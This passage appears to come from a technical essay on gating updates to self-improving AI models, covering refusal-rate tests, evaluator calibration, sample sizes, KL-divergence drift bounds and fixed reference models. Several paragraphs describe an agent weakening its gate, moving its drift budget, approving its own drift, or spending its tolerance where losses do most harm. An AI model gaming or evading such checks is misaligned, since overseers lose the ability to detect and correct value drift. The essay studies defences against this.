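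With an overstatement of only 0.10, neither gate accepted a harmful update, because the harmful updates appeared to change nothing. The calibrated gate also needed large samples. With 5,000 test items and 5,000 calibration items, it accepted 53% to 76% of the good updates, depending on the evaluator's bias. With 20,000 of each, it accepted all of them.

In another condition, the calibration sample showed an overstatement of 0.05, but the true overstatement was 0.25. The calibrated gate then accepted a harmful update in all 3,000 campaigns. Calibration therefore helps only if the evaluator is as biased on the calibration sample as it is on the test.

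The simulation does not test the drift budget. None of the simulated updates changed the protected capability, and the reference was never replaced, so no drift could build up. The evidence that a fixed reference limits gradual decline comes instead from the derivation and from Feng and colleagues' simulation.

### How many test items the guarantee requires

Lonkar gives a formula for samples large enough to make an acceptable update very likely to pass. Let g be the gap between the update's true effect and the limit. If an update does not change the refusal rate and the tolerance is 2 points, g is 0.02. When half the gap allows for error in the test and half for error in the calibration, the formula asks for

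n = 32 ln(1/e) / g² test items and m = 128 ln(1/c) / g² calibration items.

The table gives the total for one capability, with three tests per update and an error budget of 5%.

| Gap | First update | Tenth update | Hundredth update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 85,000 | 158,000 | 232,000 |
| 5 points | 338,000 | 633,000 | 928,000 |
| 2 points | 2.1 million | 4.0 million | 5.8 million |

A developer who ships every five hours could hardly collect this many human judgements. The position in the series matters less than the gap, because the error probability affects the sample size only through its logarithm.

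These sample sizes are sufficient but not necessary, because the formula covers the worst case, in which scores vary as much as their range allows. Refusal scores vary much less when a model nearly always refuses. For the first update with a gap of 2 points, the formula requires about 423,000 test items, not counting calibration. If both versions comply with about 2% of harmful requests, the usual normal approximation gives only about 10,400 requests per version at the same error probabilities, which is still about 20 times the 500 requests in the earlier example.

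### Adding up small changes in probability

A refusal rate covers only one kind of behaviour. A developer might hope to limit every kind at once by keeping each update small in KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Zou and Donz (2026), in *MMLA*, prove such a bound for models that keep learning while they work on a problem.

Let π_i be the probabilities of a model's possible answers to one request after update i. The total variation distance between two sets of probabilities, TV, is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event, such as compliance. It is 0 if they are identical and can never exceed 1. Pinsker's inequality relates it to the KL divergence:

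TV(P, Q) ≤ √( KL(P ‖ Q) / 2 ).

Total variation also obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance from the first version to the last is at most the sum of the distances between successive versions. KL divergence does not have this property, which is why the proof converts each step first. If the KL divergence of update i from the version before it is at most κ_i, then after n updates

TV(π_n, π_0) ≤ √(κ_1/2) + √(κ_2/2) + … + √(κ_n/2).

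Suppose the KL divergence of each update is at most 0.0002 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). Each update then adds √0.0001 = 0.01 to the bound. After 20 updates, the compliance rate for that request may have moved by up to 20 percentage points. After 100 updates, the bound reaches 1, the maximum possible distance between two sets of probabilities, so it no longer rules out any change.

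Yet a step of 0.0002 nats is very small. It is about the KL divergence of a rise in compliance from 2% to 2.3%, counting only whether the model complies. The bound allows a change of a full percentage point for that step, more than three times the actual change. Smaller steps tighten the bound slowly because it depends on the square root of the divergence. To keep the total within 2 points over 20 updates, each update would have to stay within 0.000002 nats.

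Limiting the total change from a fixed reference gives a much better guarantee than limiting the change in each update. If the latest version is within 0.0008 nats of the original on a given request, Pinsker's inequality implies that the probability of any behavior has changed by at most 2 percentage points, however many updates came between them. Both guarantees apply only to requests for which the developer knows the divergence. A model can stay close to the original on every test request but change a great deal on others.

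### Limiting the total step size

A developer could also limit how far training moves the weights. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, consider a cap on the sum of all the learning rates used in training. If M is this sum and m is the number of training examples, they prove that

expected generalisation gap ≤ (2LG/m) × M × e^(βM).

The generalisation gap is how much worse a model does on new examples than on its training examples. The constants L, G and β describe how strongly the loss and its gradient respond to changes in the weights. The cap keeps the model from overfitting if the new examples are of the same kind as the training examples and the training schedule does not depend on the particular examples.

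But the cap does not control what the model learns. A model that complies with every harmful request, both in training and in new tests, can have no generalisation gap. The cap also keeps the weights within a distance of G × M from their starting point, so it is a kind of drift budget for weights. But moving the same distance could make a model refuse more often or less often, and a short distance can be enough. In the experiments on recursive self-distillation, Phi-4's compliance rose by 63 points in 60 updates.

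Wang and colleagues also study a gate that accepts an update only if it reduces the true error by a minimum amount, which limits the number of updates that can pass. If the error starts at 30%, cannot go below 20%, and must fall by at least 1 point with each update, the gate can accept at most ten updates. A rolling tolerance that lets each update lower the refusal rate by up to 2 points would then allow a total fall of at most 20 points. An ordinary improvement target can therefore also limit drift, as long as the developer does not keep changing the target.

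They stress that these guarantees fail if the agent can weaken the gate. Wu and colleagues likewise keep the evaluator, the test data and the record of the error budget out of the agent's reach. A drift budget needs the same protection as a Schelling fence, because a later version of the agent may try to move it. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* cites a formal result that, under certain assumptions, a system cannot simultaneously evolve continuously, remain completely isolated and keep its safety unchanged. Having people maintain the reference and the test outside the loop would give up some of that isolation.

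### Improvement against preservation

A fixed reference can block changes that people want. An assistant should learn new facts, and its original moral judgements may have been wrong. A budget that limits distance from the original in every direction restricts corrections as much as deterioration.

Lonkar's protected tests avoid part of this problem because they limit only losses, so a model may become more accurate than the reference by any amount. But this requires a measure on which higher is always better, and moral behaviour often lacks one. Suppose the original model refuses every question about suicide, including questions from people looking for help. A later version that answers those people well would have a lower refusal rate, and a test that protects that rate would reject it. Testing harmful and harmless requests separately would solve this case, but people may also change their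 minds about which requests are harmful.

In that case, someone should compare the new version with the original and decide whether to accept the total change. If they accept it, the developer can make the new version the reference. The change is then no longer value drift, because someone has approved it as a whole. This depends on the person seeing the full distance from the original, not only the latest step. It also depends on who decides, because an agent that has already drifted might approve its own drift, as the later versions of Gandhi do.

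A policy can preserve a system's gains and still allow further ones. Feng and colleagues' stricter policies compare each update with every approved version, and no measure may fall more than the margin below its best approved value. In the simulation where software improved and then repeatedly declined and recovered, these policies reached a sensitivity and specificity of about 80%, as did the rolling reference, while the fixed reference ended at about 75%. In the simulation of steady decline, the stricter policies did nearly as well as the fixed reference, ending near 78%.

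When every proposal was a large improvement, the stricter policies approved good updates more slowly, so their average performance over the run was 75% to 76%, compared with 77% for the rolling reference and 79% for approving everything.

Someone also has to choose what to measure. Zou and Donz prove that every real change to a model's behaviour makes it worse by some measure. If two versions differ, some answer or group of answers has become less likely, and a measure that rewards exactly those answers will fall. The developer therefore cannot allow updates and also require that nothing gets worse. Choosing which losses matter is a value judgement, and the mathematics only ensures that the system keeps to that choice.

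Protecting more capabilities reduces the risk of leaving out an important one. Under Lonkar's formula, going from three tests to 30 increases the sample for each test by about 44% on the first update and by less on later updates. If each test needs its own questions, the total sample grows about fourteenfold. Lonkar also warns that an average can hide a rare catastrophe or a loss that affects one group of users. A strict rule suits those cases better than another average.

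A system that knows its budget can use all of it. If the tolerance is 2 points on each of 30 capabilities, the system could lose 2 points on all 30 and still pass. It could also concentrate the losses on the requests where they do the most damage. The developer should therefore choose a budget that would be acceptable if the system used it in full, and keep some of the test questions secret.

Because the test is noisy, the gate often rejects versions that are within the budget but close to its limit. Suppose the gate compares 500 answers from the new version with 500 from the original, which has a compliance rate of 2%. To pass, the new version must show with 95% confidence that its rate has not risen by more than 2 percentage points. A version that has not changed passes about 73% of the time, one whose rate has risen by 1 point passes only about 26% of the time, and one at the limit passes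 5% of the time. With repeated proposals, even a version at the limit would eventually pass by chance, so the gate also needs an error budget.

No one knows how quickly an ordinary loop would use up a drift budget. According to *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, existing studies do not establish how often agents drift when nobody is attacking them. Measuring that rate would require a stream of ordinary proposals, including the rejected ones. In the example where compliance rises by 0.3 points per round, the model would exceed a 2-point budget in round seven. The developer should decide before the first round whether to stop updates at that point, restore an earlier version or ask someone to review the total change.
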